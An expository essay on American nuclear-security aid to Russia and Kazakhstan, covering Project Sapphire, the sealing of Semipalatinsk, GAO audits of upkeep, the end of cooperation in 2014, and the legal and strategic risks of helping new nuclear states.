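Warhead storage sites needed similar work, although warheads are easier to count than powder. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency replaced Russia's paper records of warheads with a continuously updated electronic inventory. The US energy department's National Nuclear Security Administration also worked on warhead sites, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists among its responsibilities, along with civilian, naval and weapons-complex sites. Presidents Bush and Putin set deadlines at a meeting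 in Bratislava in 2005. William Tobey, an official at the agency, told The Foreign Service Journal (2007) that it had finished about 75 per cent of its assigned warhead sites and was ahead of schedule.

### Project Sapphire: taking the material away

Sometimes removing nuclear material was simpler than guarding it. In 1993 Vitaly Mette, the director of the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in north-eastern Kazakhstan, offered to sell an American diplomat, Andy Weber, about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. According to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*, the plant had held the uranium since 1981, when the Soviet Union ended a project to build submarines fuelled by it, and Moscow had apparently forgotten about it.

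Weber and Elwood Gift, an engineer from Oak Ridge in Tennessee, inspected the uranium in March 1994 and took samples. Tests showed it was more than 90 per cent enriched, which made it suitable for weapons. Kazakhstan had no use for it, and even with better fences the country would have had to pay guards indefinitely. The Kazakh and American governments agreed to fly it to the United States.

A team of 31 Americans worked in secret at the plant from 14 October to 11 November 1994, twelve hours a day and six days a week, repacking the uranium into 448 shipping containers. Trucks took it from the plant at three in the morning, according to Kassenova's *Project Sapphire* (2022). American transport planes flew it to Delaware on 20 and 21 November, refuelling in the air, and it went on by road to Oak Ridge to be diluted into reactor fuel. According to Kazakh accounts cited in the Nuclear Threat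 Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*, Nazarbayev initiated the project and Russia knew all about it.

Published figures for the uranium range from 581 to 604 kilograms. Transitions Online's *The Changing Nuclear Threat* reported a year later that the team had removed more than the plant had declared. The surplus is worrying because it means that the plant's records were wrong, and a thief could have taken the undeclared uranium without the stock falling below the declared amount. The team also found empty canisters with addresses in Tehran, which give some support to the fear of Iranian buyers but do not prove that any uranium went to Iran.

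Sapphire took little more than a year from Mette's offer to the flight. Afterwards, nobody had to maintain sensors or pay guards for that uranium. But removal works only where the owner is willing to give up the material, and Russia was not willing to give up most of its own.

### Semipalatinsk: seventeen years to seal a test site

Plutonium at the Semipalatinsk test site was much harder to deal with. The Soviet Union had carried out 456 nuclear tests there. Most of the blasts scattered the leftover plutonium through tonnes of rock, where a thief could hardly recover it. But some tests were safety trials or studies of how plutonium behaves under shock. These produced little or no nuclear explosion and left usable plutonium in tunnels, boreholes and large steel chambers.

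The first American project there began in 1993, cost $6 million, and closed 181 tunnels and 13 shafts. It was meant to prevent future tests, and the Americans were allowed only fifty metres into the tunnels, so they left the plutonium in place. Local people, many of them desperately poor, then broke in to steal copper cable and steel rails. Some bypassed the plugs at the entrances by drilling down from above. In 2003 Kazakh scientists reported that scavengers had breached more than 70 per cent of the tunnels at Degelen Mountain, the main underground site.

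Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, visited Semipalatinsk in April 1998. He found an unguarded gate and miles of trenches that only heavy machinery could have dug. He estimated that the area might contain 200 kilograms of plutonium, enough for at least a dozen weapons. Only the Russians knew where the plutonium was. In July he travelled to Arzamas-16 and raised the matter with its director, Radi Ilkaev, who told him that Russia was finished with Semipalatinsk forever. Hecker showed him photographs of the trenches. The next day Ilkaev introduced him to two scientists who had worked at the site.

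In 1999 the three sides agreed that the United States would pay, Russia would provide the information and Kazakhstan would do the fieldwork. They started with the shallow boreholes, which they decided to cover with a concrete dome. Work began in August 2000, but American funding stopped in 2001, partly because the aid agreement with Kazakhstan had lapsed. Scavengers could now tell from the half-built dome where to dig, and some broke into the boreholes. Russian scientists had made a rough inventory before construction. When they compared it with a new survey, they concluded that nobody had taken any plutonium. Workers finished the dome in August 2003.

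The Russians disclosed the remaining locations a few at a time, waiting to see how the Americans behaved before revealing more. In 2004 and 2005 crews dealt with six of the steel chambers, mostly by filling them with cement and sand so that thieves could neither carry the plutonium off nor easily separate it. Scavengers had already prised one chamber open. The Russians did not reveal until April 2005 that Degelen Mountain still held about 100 kilograms of recoverable plutonium, along with weapon components that could have helped a thief build a fairly sophisticated bomb. They agreed to take two of the three most sensitive items back to Russia and to bury the third in concrete.

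In 2009 the United States helped install fences, trenches, video towers and 500 sensors. By the time the work ended in October 2012, a response force was stationed about twenty minutes away. That was close enough because a thief would need heavy machinery and a good deal of time to get through the concrete. The whole operation cost $150 million over seventeen years.

Secrecy caused much of the delay and also ruled out quietly returning the plutonium to Russia. Kazakhstan was legally obliged to declare the plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectors, but none of the three governments wanted the agency involved, so they called the plutonium "nuclear waste" in their documents. Russian law forbade the import of such waste.

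### Why Russia preferred help outside the warhead

Russia accepted blankets within weeks of the 1992 agreement, but seven years later it was arguing with the United States over how to inspect scraps of plutonium in a hole in Kazakhstan. The Americans needed a spectrometer, an instrument that measures radiation, to confirm that plutonium was present, but it could also reveal the secret, exact mix of plutonium isotopes, or varieties, that Russia used in its bombs. Scientists from the two countries agreed that the Americans could look briefly at the reading, erase it at once and bury any samples.

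A fence or a railcar reveals much less about the weapon it protects than a component inside the warhead would. The recipient can also inspect the equipment on arrival, as Mikhailov's ministry insisted on doing, and install it without the supplier present. A weapon still works if the foreign fence around it fails, but it may not work when needed if a foreign component inside it fails or has been tampered with. To accept such components, Russia would have had to trust the United States with the "always" half of its deterrent, that weapons work when ordered, as well as the "never" half, that they don't detonate without authorization.

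The fear of spying was also reasonable. When Hecker proposed the Semipalatinsk project, Evgeny Avrorin, a senior scientist at Chelyabinsk-70, told him it sounded like intelligence work. Byron Ristvet, who later managed the project for the Americans, says he was never tempted to use it for espionage. But he also says American analysts studied satellite pictures of the work, guessed what the crews had done, and checked their guesses against his trip reports. They hoped this would help them interpret underground sites in Iran, China and North Korea. Regular access to Russian warheads would have been far more useful to American intelligence than a clean-up in Kazakhstan. The American and Russian laboratories dealt with warheads separately from the clean-up, through the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX).

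### What the official totals count

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives the results as of May 2013, with baselines from about 1994 and targets for 2018:

| Item | Baseline | Done by May 2013 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 |
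| Mobile missile launchers destroyed | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Submarine missile launchers eliminated | 728 | 492 | 612 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Test tunnels and holes sealed | 194 | 194 | 194 |
| Warhead storage sites upgraded | – | 24 | 24 |
| Train shipments of warheads | – | 616 | 829 |

The figure of 7,616 warheads needs careful interpretation. The agency explains elsewhere that it deactivated "up to" that many by destroying the missiles associated with them. A deactivated warhead has lost its missile but may still be intact in a bunker. Russia had refused to let Americans watch dismantlement, so they could count destroyed missiles and silos much more confidently than dismantled warheads.

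The total cost is harder to work out because the Defense, Energy and State Departments each paid for parts of the work from their own budgets. The amounts grew quickly after the first $400 million. In September 2001 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency awarded a $5 billion contract, shared by five American companies, for five years of its projects. That contract did not include the Energy Department's separate work on nuclear material.

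Most of the scorecard measures completed work. This is a good measure for dismantled submarines, which nobody is likely to rebuild, but a weaker one for security. For example, the scorecard lists 194 sealed tunnels and holes as 100 per cent of the target. That total matches the 181 tunnels and 13 shafts that the first project at Semipalatinsk closed, and scavengers had reopened most of those by 2003.

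## Whether the protection lasted when the help ended

Alarms and cameras need electricity, spare parts and somebody to watch the screens, so they can fail without any intruder, whereas scavengers had to break into the sealed tunnels at Semipalatinsk. In the imaginary institute described earlier, the guards needed the fence alarm to reach the burglar in time. If that alarm breaks and nobody repairs it, he gets away with the uranium, even though the institute still has nearly all of its new equipment.

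Security lasts when the recipient pays for the system, maintains it and believes in it after the helper has left. A helper can deliver every fence and sensor on its list without achieving this. *Responding to the Threat of Nuclear Terrorism*, a 2006 National Academies report by a committee of American scientific advisers, calls the transition "indigenization", meaning that Russia would take over managing, maintaining and paying for the protection of its material, at a level that matched the threat from terrorists. The committee preferred this word to "sustainability", which might suggest that Russia had to keep the American systems exactly as installed, perhaps with permanent American funding. If an imported sensor broke, for example, a Russian manager should be free to protect the room equally well in another way.

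### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reviewed the work in Russia since 1993. Its early reports describe how Russian secrecy kept the programme away from much of the material. In 2001, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* reported that the American energy department was improving the security of 192 tonnes of weapons-usable material, but that Russian worries about secrets were holding up work on several hundred tonnes more. Two years later, GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* reported that the new systems helped to protect 32 per cent of the material.

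By late 2006 the department had spent about $1.3 billion on sites in Russia and other countries, and said it had "secured" 175 of the 210 buildings in its plan. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found that 51 of the 175 were unfinished. The department called a building secure once it had received "rapid" upgrades, such as bricked-up windows, stronger doors and a two-person rule. The sensors, cameras and computerized accounts usually came a year or two later, and they included most of the measures against theft by employees, which the department considered the greatest threat. If only finished buildings count, the programme had secured 59 per cent of its target, not 83 per cent. GAO advised the department to change the measure, and later recorded that it had done so.

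The plan also left out two plants where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads. The department believed the plants held hundreds of tonnes of material. In 2004 it showed senior Russian officials round Pantex, the equivalent American plant in Texas, hoping for a visit in return. Rosatom, the Russian atomic agency, refused. It also turned down help that would not have required any visits, so it objected to more than having foreigners on the site. Its officials may have distrusted the equipment or thought they did not need it.

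Rosatom also barred GAO's auditors from all its sites when they arrived in Russia for the 2007 report, because they were not on an agreed list of 185 names. They instead visited four research institutes outside Rosatom's control. Their findings on maintenance there may not apply to the weapons plants, which had more guards and held more secret information.

The clearest case of decay was at a site where the Americans had finished their work in 1998. Russia kept them out from 1999 until 2002, and they returned to find the equipment in severe disrepair. The department had made no specific plans to maintain it, and repairs cost about $800,000. At three of the four institutes the auditors visited, officials doubted they could afford maintenance once American money stopped.

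Some of the trouble was bureaucratic. Russian law required equipment at nuclear sites to be certified, but the instruments for measuring nuclear material at eight sites were uncertified, so the Russian government might refuse to pay for their upkeep. The energy department had also bought cameras to let Russian officials check whether guards were alert and staff were following the rules, but Rosatom did not want them, and 367 had been in storage since 2002.

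In 2002 Congress ordered the department to work towards a system that Russia alone would support by January 2013. The department expected to spend about $438 million between 2007 and 2013 to prepare sites in Russia and elsewhere for the change. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2010) judged that the department would probably miss the deadline and questioned how committed Russian leaders were to the cooperation. Congress moved the deadline to January 2018, but Russia ended most of the work in December 2014.

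GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) gives the fullest account of what protection remained. It covers 25 sites that held nuclear material but leaves out the warhead stores. American teams had rated each site on seven aspects of its ability to keep its security system running, including training, maintenance, testing and knowledge of costs. Between the ratings GAO reported in 2010 and the last ones, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half, but many sites still had low ratings.

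Sites also differed in how much of the planned work they finished. Staff estimated that one site had finished 90 per cent of its projects. Another still had several kilometres of fencing, towers and sensors to install, and the Americans never learned whether it installed them. A third lost a $1 million project to move its guards closer to the material, because Russia ended cooperation before signing the contract. The American teams' most common concerns in their closing reports included slow guards, too little testing and too little money for upkeep.

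### Whether Russian managers believed in it

American officials feared that thieves would take uranium and build a bomb. Their Russian counterparts worried more about sabotage, particularly by Chechen militants, and about attacks on nuclear power stations. So Russian managers wanted strong outer fences to keep attackers off the site, while the Americans wanted to protect the rooms where the material was kept. For years the US energy department argued that outer fences added little, although Russian regulations required them.

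The department controlled the money and usually got its way. Two Russian managers showed inspection reports to the National Academies committee. The reports listed faults at their facilities that the American programme was not addressing. The managers intended to fix those faults first, which made sense because their own inspectors could punish them. A former facility director, by then prominent in the Russian government, said that if his budget had grown he would have improved the bus service for his employees, and that nuclear security would have been very low on his list.

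His answer is one anecdote, but the committee heard much the same from other Russians. The National Academies' *The Need for Russian Champions of MPC&A* concludes that the government and the sites would have had little interest in the programme without Russia's economic hardship and the offer of American money. Many officials still trusted the Soviet method of gates, guards and guns. The fourth premise of the shared-danger argument, that the recipient will accept the help and use it, was therefore easy to satisfy while the help was free. It was much less certain that managers would keep using the equipment once they had to pay for it.

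Some Russian institutions took over the work themselves. The committee's best example was the Russian navy, whose leaders seemed fully committed to running their security systems indefinitely. A training centre in Obninsk, near Moscow, had handed all 27 of its courses to Russian instructors. At a reactor institute in Dimitrovgrad, Russian staff did the daily maintenance of a storage facility that the Americans had helped to equip, though the United States still paid a contractor to test and service the system twice a year.

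The National Research Council's *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006) proposed a ten-year fund of about $500 million, financed by Russia and other G8 countries, that would gradually shift the cost of security to the Russian government. The council's *Protecting Nuclear Weapons Material in Russia* (1999) reprinted advice from 1997 to buy more Russian equipment and set aside part of Russia's income from uranium sales for security. Both proposals would have given the sites money that did not depend on a yearly vote in Washington.

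### The argument over diverted money

Some American critics thought the aid could make the United States less safe even if it was all spent as intended. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wanted Congress to end the Nunn-Lugar funding, arguing that it had eased the Russian military's budget problems and so freed money for the war in Chechnya and for new weapons.

This could happen without any fraud. Suppose a project costs $100 million and Russia would have spent $30 million on a smaller version. If the United States pays for the whole project, Russia can spend its $30 million on missiles or anything else it wants. The $100 million in aid then adds only $70 million to spending on nuclear security.

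Congress had anticipated this problem. The American statute, as reproduced by the online law library Chan Robles, required the President to certify every year that a recipient was committed to forgoing military modernization beyond its "legitimate defense requirements". That standard is vague, and certifying a commitment is easier than checking a budget. Dvorkin (2015), in *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, recalls that Republicans later cited Russia's spending on its arsenal as proof that it could dismantle old weapons on its own. Congress cut the funding in 2002. By his account, it restored the money after the Baker-Cutler report warned that Russian weapons could reach terrorists or hostile states.

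The best reply is that Russia would have spent very little of its own money on guarding nuclear material. If the former director would have bought buses rather than an alarm, the Americans did not save him money by providing one. The energy department also gave Russian guards helmets, radios and winter uniforms, but the rules did not let it supply weapons or ammunition or pay their wages. These limits kept American money from covering some obvious expenses, although the free uniforms still saved the Russian government the cost of buying them.

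The reply is weaker for the destruction of missiles. Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, writes that the programme destroyed only missiles near the end of their extended service lives. He was rebutting Russians who thought the Americans were disarming their country. But if the missiles were due for retirement anyway, Russia would eventually have had to pay for at least some of the work, and American aid may have saved it that money.

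The Russian Foreign Ministry, cited by von Twickel (2012), put Nunn-Lugar spending in Russia at about $5 billion since 1992, or roughly $250 million a year. Even if every dollar replaced one that Russia would have spent, the programme cannot have freed more than that amount of Russian money a year on average.

Annual Russian budgets for guarding, storage and dismantlement at each site would do much to settle the dispute. The years after 2014 offer a partial test. If Russia raised its security spending to make up for the lost aid, some of the American money had probably been replacing Russian money, at least towards the end. If it did not, the aid had added to Russian spending, but the protection was likely to decay without it. The people GAO interviewed for its 2020 audit disagreed about whether Russia was spending enough. Even good figures for the years after 2014 would be weak evidence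 about the 1990s, when Russia was much poorer.

The more confident defenders of the aid are that Russia would not have paid for the equipment, the less reason they have to expect it to pay for the upkeep.

### Why nobody can count prevented thefts

An employee who decides not to steal after noticing a new radiation detector at the gate will not report that he had considered it, and inventory records will not reveal a theft from a stock that nobody has measured. The National Academies committee therefore saw no basis for estimating how many attempts had gone unreported or how many thefts had succeeded.

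The available figures came from Russian officials. In 1996 they told a visiting American committee of 23 attempted thefts up to that time, at a limited number of facilities. In 2003 they told another committee of only three since 1996, and said the Federal Security Service had foiled all three inside the facility or close to it. The new equipment may have contributed to the decline. But the Russian economy was also recovering, which gave workers less reason to steal, and the officials had their own reasons for choosing what to tell foreign visitors.

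Seizures of smuggled material are harder to hide, because they often happen in another country. In January 2007 the press reported that Georgia had caught a Russian citizen trying to sell about 100 grams of highly enriched uranium. A bomb could take as little as 25 kilograms, 250 times that amount. A seizure proves that somebody got material past the guards, but not necessarily when. Uranium that turns up in 2007 could have left a storeroom in 1993, before new equipment could have stopped it. The number of seizures also depends on how skilled the police and the smugglers are, so a rise or fall may not reflect a change in how well the material is guarded.

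Tests at the sites come closer to measuring whether the protection works. A team playing the thief can find out whether the alarm goes off and the guards arrive in time. The National Academies committee wanted Russian specialists to lead such exercises, and it wanted measures of how well the whole system worked instead of counts of installed parts. But a test covers only the thefts its designers thought of, and because Russia controls access to its sites, it can decide who sees the results.

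Consolidation, or moving material into fewer buildings, is the easiest to interpret, because uranium cannot be stolen from an emptied storeroom even if nobody maintains the alarm. But Russian facilities often wanted to keep material they had no use for, because it justified keeping their staff. In 2006 the committee knew of few public successes outside the navy's programme in reducing the number of facilities with material, although several facilities were gathering theirs into fewer places on site. In 2010 GAO still described the results of the American consolidation programme in Russia as limited.

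This evidence makes it likely that the help reduced the risk of theft, particularly in the 1990s, when some sites lacked even a detector at the exit. It is not enough to estimate how many thefts the programme prevented or how much it spent per theft prevented.

### How cooperation ended, 2012–2014

In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the Nunn-Lugar agreement when it expired the following year. A deputy foreign minister said Russia now had much more money, and officials disliked being treated as recipients of aid. According to The Moscow Times, the ministry wanted "a different and more modern legal framework". Senator Lugar, who had held talks in Moscow that August, said officials had spoken only of amending the agreement.

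Russia instead offered an equal partnership, using the two countries' experience to help others with nuclear security. Dvorkin reports that Russians were generally very satisfied with the aid. But some senior officials complained about waste and found it humiliating that American specialists learned state secrets while working at military sites. Wounded pride and better finances explain the decision fairly well, even if Russians' opinion of the security improvements had not changed.

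The agreement lapsed in June 2013, but work on nuclear material continued under a 2003 multilateral agreement. Russia's seizure of Crimea and the American sanctions that followed made cooperation much harder, and in December 2014 Russia ended nearly all of it in response to the sanctions.

Beginning with the fiscal year 2015 budget, Congress largely barred the National Nuclear Security Administration, which ran the programme, from funding new work in Russia. The energy secretary could waive the ban, but none had done so by the time of GAO's 2020 audit. By then Congress had also tightened the conditions for a waiver, requiring an urgent nuclear threat in Russia and the agreement of the secretaries of defence and state.

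Some contact continued. Some projects ran until their contracts expired, and the Americans kept advising Rostekhnadzor, Russia's civilian nuclear regulator, which received technical support on 11 regulations. The National Nuclear Security Administration argued that such exchanges were not assistance, because both sides shared the costs and learned from the exchanges. Better regulations may last longer than equipment such as cameras, but GAO's interviewees did not know whether the sites followed them and thought the fines were negligible.

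In 2017 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and a Russian research group listed 51 possible joint projects, including research on protecting storage sites from drones. Russia would not discuss security without also discussing nuclear energy and science, which the United States had refused to do. A partnership of equals would also have had a practical problem, because many Russian sites could not afford to send staff to a workshop.

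### Russian sites without American help

Few Americans have visited the Russian sites since 2014, so the United States has lost most of its knowledge of conditions there, along with its influence. The experts GAO interviewed in 2020 thought that Russia had probably kept up its defences against outside attackers, but they were more worried about employees. Russian managers had never given that threat much priority, and when cooperation ended, the government did not require protection against it. One expert noted that the security services had tightened control over the closed cities where most of the nuclear material is. This may have made theft harder in the short run, but it could also encourage managers to rely on guards and neglect their records of the material. Equipment from the mid-1990s would now be about thirty years old, and American teams already considered some of the early cameras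 and monitors obsolete in 2014.

By fiscal year 2009, the US National Nuclear Security Administration's programmes against the spread of nuclear weapons had reached over 100 countries, and it spent more than $2 billion on them that year. But Russia has the largest stock of nuclear material in the world, and since 2014 it has had to pay for nuclear security almost entirely by itself. The few contacts that remained in 2020 are unlikely to have grown since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

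New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal as obstacles to extending it, and finds that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. The treaty did not cover how Russia guards its storerooms, so its expiry does not directly weaken their security. But if Russia now builds or deploys more warheads, it will have more to guard and move by rail.

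## Two ways help could increase the danger

Russia inherited its nuclear weapons, so nobody could claim that American blankets and railcars had encouraged it to build them. But when a government has just tested its first bomb, other governments are watching how the world treats it, and it may not yet have decided whether to keep its few warheads in pieces in a vault or ready on missiles. Help with locks could encourage the other governments to build their own bombs, and could make the new nuclear state more willing to keep its warheads ready. Either effect might harm the helper more than the danger it set out to remove, which would make the third premise of the shared-danger argument false.

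Help can appear to approve a new nuclear arsenal and so encourage others to build one. This endorsement risk depends on others learning about the help, so secrecy reduces it, but it can do harm even if the recipient never uses the equipment. Help can also make weapons safer, and the recipient's commanders may then keep them assembled or on alert more often. This readiness risk, which worried some American officials in 1962, is the same whether or not the help stays secret.

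### Rewarding a state for building the bomb

*Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996), by four American officers on a fellowship at Harvard, proposes that the United States consider helping new nuclear states protect their weapons once every other policy has failed. The officers expected critics to say that this would reward proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new states. They replied that a nuclear programme takes such a huge investment that a government has committed itself long before anyone offers to help secure its weapons, so the offer is unlikely to change its mind.

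That argument is persuasive about the recipient but not about the next government to consider a bomb, which can see how the last one was treated. The officers cite the analyst Lewis Dunn, who put military needs first among states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons but also listed standing abroad, prestige at home and pressure from a country's own officials and scientists. A visit from American weapons engineers would not protect a state from invasion, but it could add to its prestige by suggesting that the United States had accepted it as a nuclear power.

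Steven Miller, who directed Harvard's programme on international security, wrote in 1993 that helping new nuclear states could threaten the whole system of rules built on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most countries have promised under that treaty not to build a bomb. They have less reason to keep that promise if a neighbour that broke the rules, or never signed, gets technical help from Washington.

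Governments face a similar problem with ransom. Once kidnappers hold a hostage, paying may save a life, but kidnappers who expect payment will take more hostages. The United States wants every government considering a bomb to expect no help, but once one has a badly guarded bomb, helping may be the better choice. A quiet exception encourages others less than a standing promise like Harold Agnew's. But as the officers point out, even one exception sets a precedent, and a state that later receives less money than the last one may see that as hostile.

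There is some evidence that expectations like these matter. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), a statistical study of countries from 1950 to 2000, tries to explain why American sanctions against nuclear programmes so rarely work. Countries that depend on the United States for trade or protection have the most to lose from sanctions, and the threat alone has apparently deterred them. Since the late 1970s, the only regimes to pursue the bomb and incur sanctions have been insulated, inward-looking ones, which care least about them.

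If an offer of help made punishment look less certain, the damage would be among countries that had never started a programme, where it would be hard to notice. But a lock for its weapons would make up for little of the trade a country loses to sanctions. A helper could share the lock and keep its sanctions in place, and other governments would probably pay more attention to the sanctions.

### Condemn, strike or assist

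By denying countries critical materials, the rules against proliferation also make it more likely that a state that defies them will end up with an unsafe arsenal. *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (Feaver and Niou, 1996) starts from this side effect.

Their formal models have two players, the United States and a state that is acquiring the bomb. The United States can condemn, upholding the rules in the hope that the other state will give up its weapons. It can strike, to keep that state from becoming a nuclear power. Or it can assist, conceding that the state has the bomb and trying to make the weapons safer. The right choice depends on what the United States wants, what kind of state it faces and how far the programme has got.

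A "purist" American government puts stopping proliferation first, while a "pragmatist" one wants weapons to be safe once they exist, so it is more open to helping. The other state can be large or small, friendly or hostile, and more or less willing to take risks. Size matters because attacking a large state could start a war much worse than any accident. If the state is hostile, the weapons the United States helps make more dependable might be aimed at Americans.

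Feaver and Niou divide a nuclear programme into four phases: before the state has made a weapon, after it has made one but before deployment, during deployment, and after full deployment. Before the state has a weapon, persuasion may still work, and an offer of help would undermine it. After full deployment, much less is left to prevent, and an attacker would have to find every warhead.

This explains why helping an established great power differs from helping a new nuclear state. In 1962 the Soviet Union was hostile, but it was also enormous and had already deployed its weapons. Condemnation was not going to disarm it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not yet exist, so American officials conceded nothing by telling Moscow about locks. If they helped a small state with two untested warheads, they might give up a real chance of reversing its nuclear program.

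American advice in the 1960s fits this distinction. In 1965, a government committee on proliferation chaired by Roswell Gilpatric concluded that the United States should consider helping Britain, France and the Soviet Union with safety devices, according to an article by the political scientist Dan Caldwell that Frketic and colleagues quote. The committee did not include China, which had exploded its first bomb in October 1964. But helping China would have been difficult anyway, because the United States had no diplomatic relations with it.

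Feaver and Niou give special attention to a small enemy such as North Korea. They treat the contest as a signalling game, in which each side knows its own type but has to guess the other's, and a side's actions may reveal its type. North Korea wants an equilibrium (a pattern of choices that neither side can improve on alone) in which the United States never attacks, whichever type it is. The United States wants one in which North Korea never deploys nuclear weapons, whichever type it is. An early offer of help could be a mistake, because it might reveal that the Americans were pragmatists and make a threat to attack less believable.

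North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, after years of American pressure and bargaining but no attack. That outcome was closer to what North Korea wanted than to what the United States wanted. Pressure and force can also make an accident more likely, as Frketic and colleagues point out. Sanctions take money from a state that may already be short of it for guards and safety, and an air strike could set off a weapon or provoke the use of one. The risks of helping should therefore be compared with the risks of condemning or striking. Neither condemnation nor a strike makes the existing weapons safer unless it removes them.

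### What the treaty and American law forbid

In Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to manufacture them, acquire them or gain control over them. Under the treaty's 1967 cutoff, India and Pakistan are legally non-nuclear-weapon states even though they have nuclear weapons. The promise not to assist therefore does not restrict help to Russia, France or China, but it may restrict help to every newer nuclear state.

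Miller thought that sharing information or technology about nuclear weapons, including locks, with any state that got the bomb after 1967 would breach the treaty, even if the helper cared only about safety. Frketic and colleagues replied that a lock does not help anyone manufacture or acquire a weapon, because the weapon already exists. They conceded that somebody might read "control over such weapons" to include locks, but argued that the treaty was meant to stop states from gaining control in order to use weapons, not from improving control to prevent their use. They also cited Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who told the President in 1968 that the relevant article was designed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

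The officers have the better argument when the help is a general description of a lock, or a switch added to a finished bomb, but their argument is weaker for anything that goes inside the warhead. A state with ten warheads may be making its eleventh, and advice on designing that one to survive a fire is hard to separate from help with manufacturing it. The American government has taken the stricter view at least twice. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a New York Times report on Pakistan, the main disputed case. According to the report, weapons scientists favoured sharing security techniques with Pakistan in 1998 and 2001, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled this illegal under both the treaty and American law.

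The American law is the Atomic Energy Act. The original act of 1946 barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country, even Britain, which had helped to develop the first bomb. Congress relaxed it for allies in 1954 and 1958. The law still protects "Restricted Data", which is, roughly, secret information about making nuclear weapons and the material for them. The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* forbids any exchange of it with other nations outside a few exceptions. These follow the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, in a section on international cooperation:

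| What the President may let officials share data for | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Civilian reactors, health and safety, and other peaceful uses | No data on the design or manufacture of weapons |
| Defence plans, training and compatible delivery systems | The recipient contributes substantially to mutual defence |
| Improving the recipient's own nuclear weapons | The same, and the recipient has already made substantial progress on weapons |
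| Control of and accounting for weapons and material (added in 1994) | Sharing promotes the security of both nations |

For the last three, the President must also find that sharing does not create an unreasonable risk to American security. Until 1994, the United States could use the exceptions to improve an ally's bombs but had no clear way to share secret data that would keep a rival's bombs from being stolen. The 1994 exception does not require an alliance. It covers "control of and accounting for atomic weapons", which could include coded locks, although it does not mention them. Using it for a newer nuclear state would not settle the dispute over the treaty.

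The law restricts secret data, not all discussion of locks. An official who describes a lock in general terms, as John McNaughton did at Ann Arbor in 1962, needs no exception if the description contains nothing classified.

### Seat belts and assembled weapons

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety rules for cars had saved fewer lives than engineers expected. He thought drivers who felt protected by seat belts and padded dashboards drove less carefully, which cancelled part of the benefit and put pedestrians in more danger. Later research has mostly found that seat belts save lives on balance. But his reasoning applies wherever a safety device makes a risky activity less dangerous for the person who chooses it, while other people bear part of the risk.

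A nuclear commander whose warheads have no locks has a good reason to keep them apart from their missiles, or even in pieces, because a complete weapon might go off in a fire or be seized by a mutinous unit. A lock weakens that reason, so it may make him more willing to keep weapons assembled and mounted on missiles.

Feaver has argued that disassembled weapons may be safer than locked ones. A plotter who has a locked bomb needs only the code to use it, but to use one in pieces he has to collect the parts from different custodians and know how to put them together. Fire cannot cause a nuclear explosion in a bomb whose core is in another building. If a government that receives locks assembles weapons it would otherwise have kept in pieces, the help has replaced a strong barrier with a weaker one. Disassembly offers less protection against a thief who only wants the plutonium, because a separate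 core is easier to carry away than a whole bomb.

### How much extra alert would cancel the benefit

Some invented figures show how the two effects of a lock compare. Suppose that an arsenal would have a 0.001 chance of an accidental or unauthorized detonation in a year spent entirely on alert, and a 0.00001 chance in a year spent entirely in storage. The state keeps its weapons on alert for 5 per cent of the time. Its total risk is:

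yearly risk = share of time on alert × alert risk + share of time in storage × storage risk

0.05 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.00001 = 0.0000595, or about 1 in 17,000

More than four-fifths of this comes from the few weeks on alert. Now a helper provides a lock that cuts the alert risk to 0.0002 and leaves the storage risk as it was. If the state does not change its habits, its total risk falls by two-thirds:

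0.05 × 0.0002 + 0.95 × 0.00001 = 0.0000195, or about 1 in 51,000

To find out how much extra alert would cancel the benefit, let *a* be the new share of time on alert, and set the new risk equal to the old one:

0.0002*a* + 0.00001(1 − *a*) = 0.0000595

0.00019*a* = 0.0000495

*a* ≈ 0.26

The lock therefore lowers the total risk unless the state raises its time on alert from 5 per cent to more than about 26 per cent. If the state spent 15 per cent of its time on alert, the risk would be about a third lower than before the help, and at 50 per cent it would be about three-quarters higher.

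With these risk figures, the break-even point is always about 5.2 times the original share of time on alert. A state that starts at 1 per cent would cancel the benefit by going above roughly 5 per cent, while one that already spends more than about 19 per cent of its time on alert could not cancel it even by staying on alert all year. This is another reason to treat established powers differently. The United States and the Soviet Union kept large forces on alert for much of the Cold War, so a lock could add little danger there, but it could add much more in a new nuclear state that keeps its bombs in pieces.

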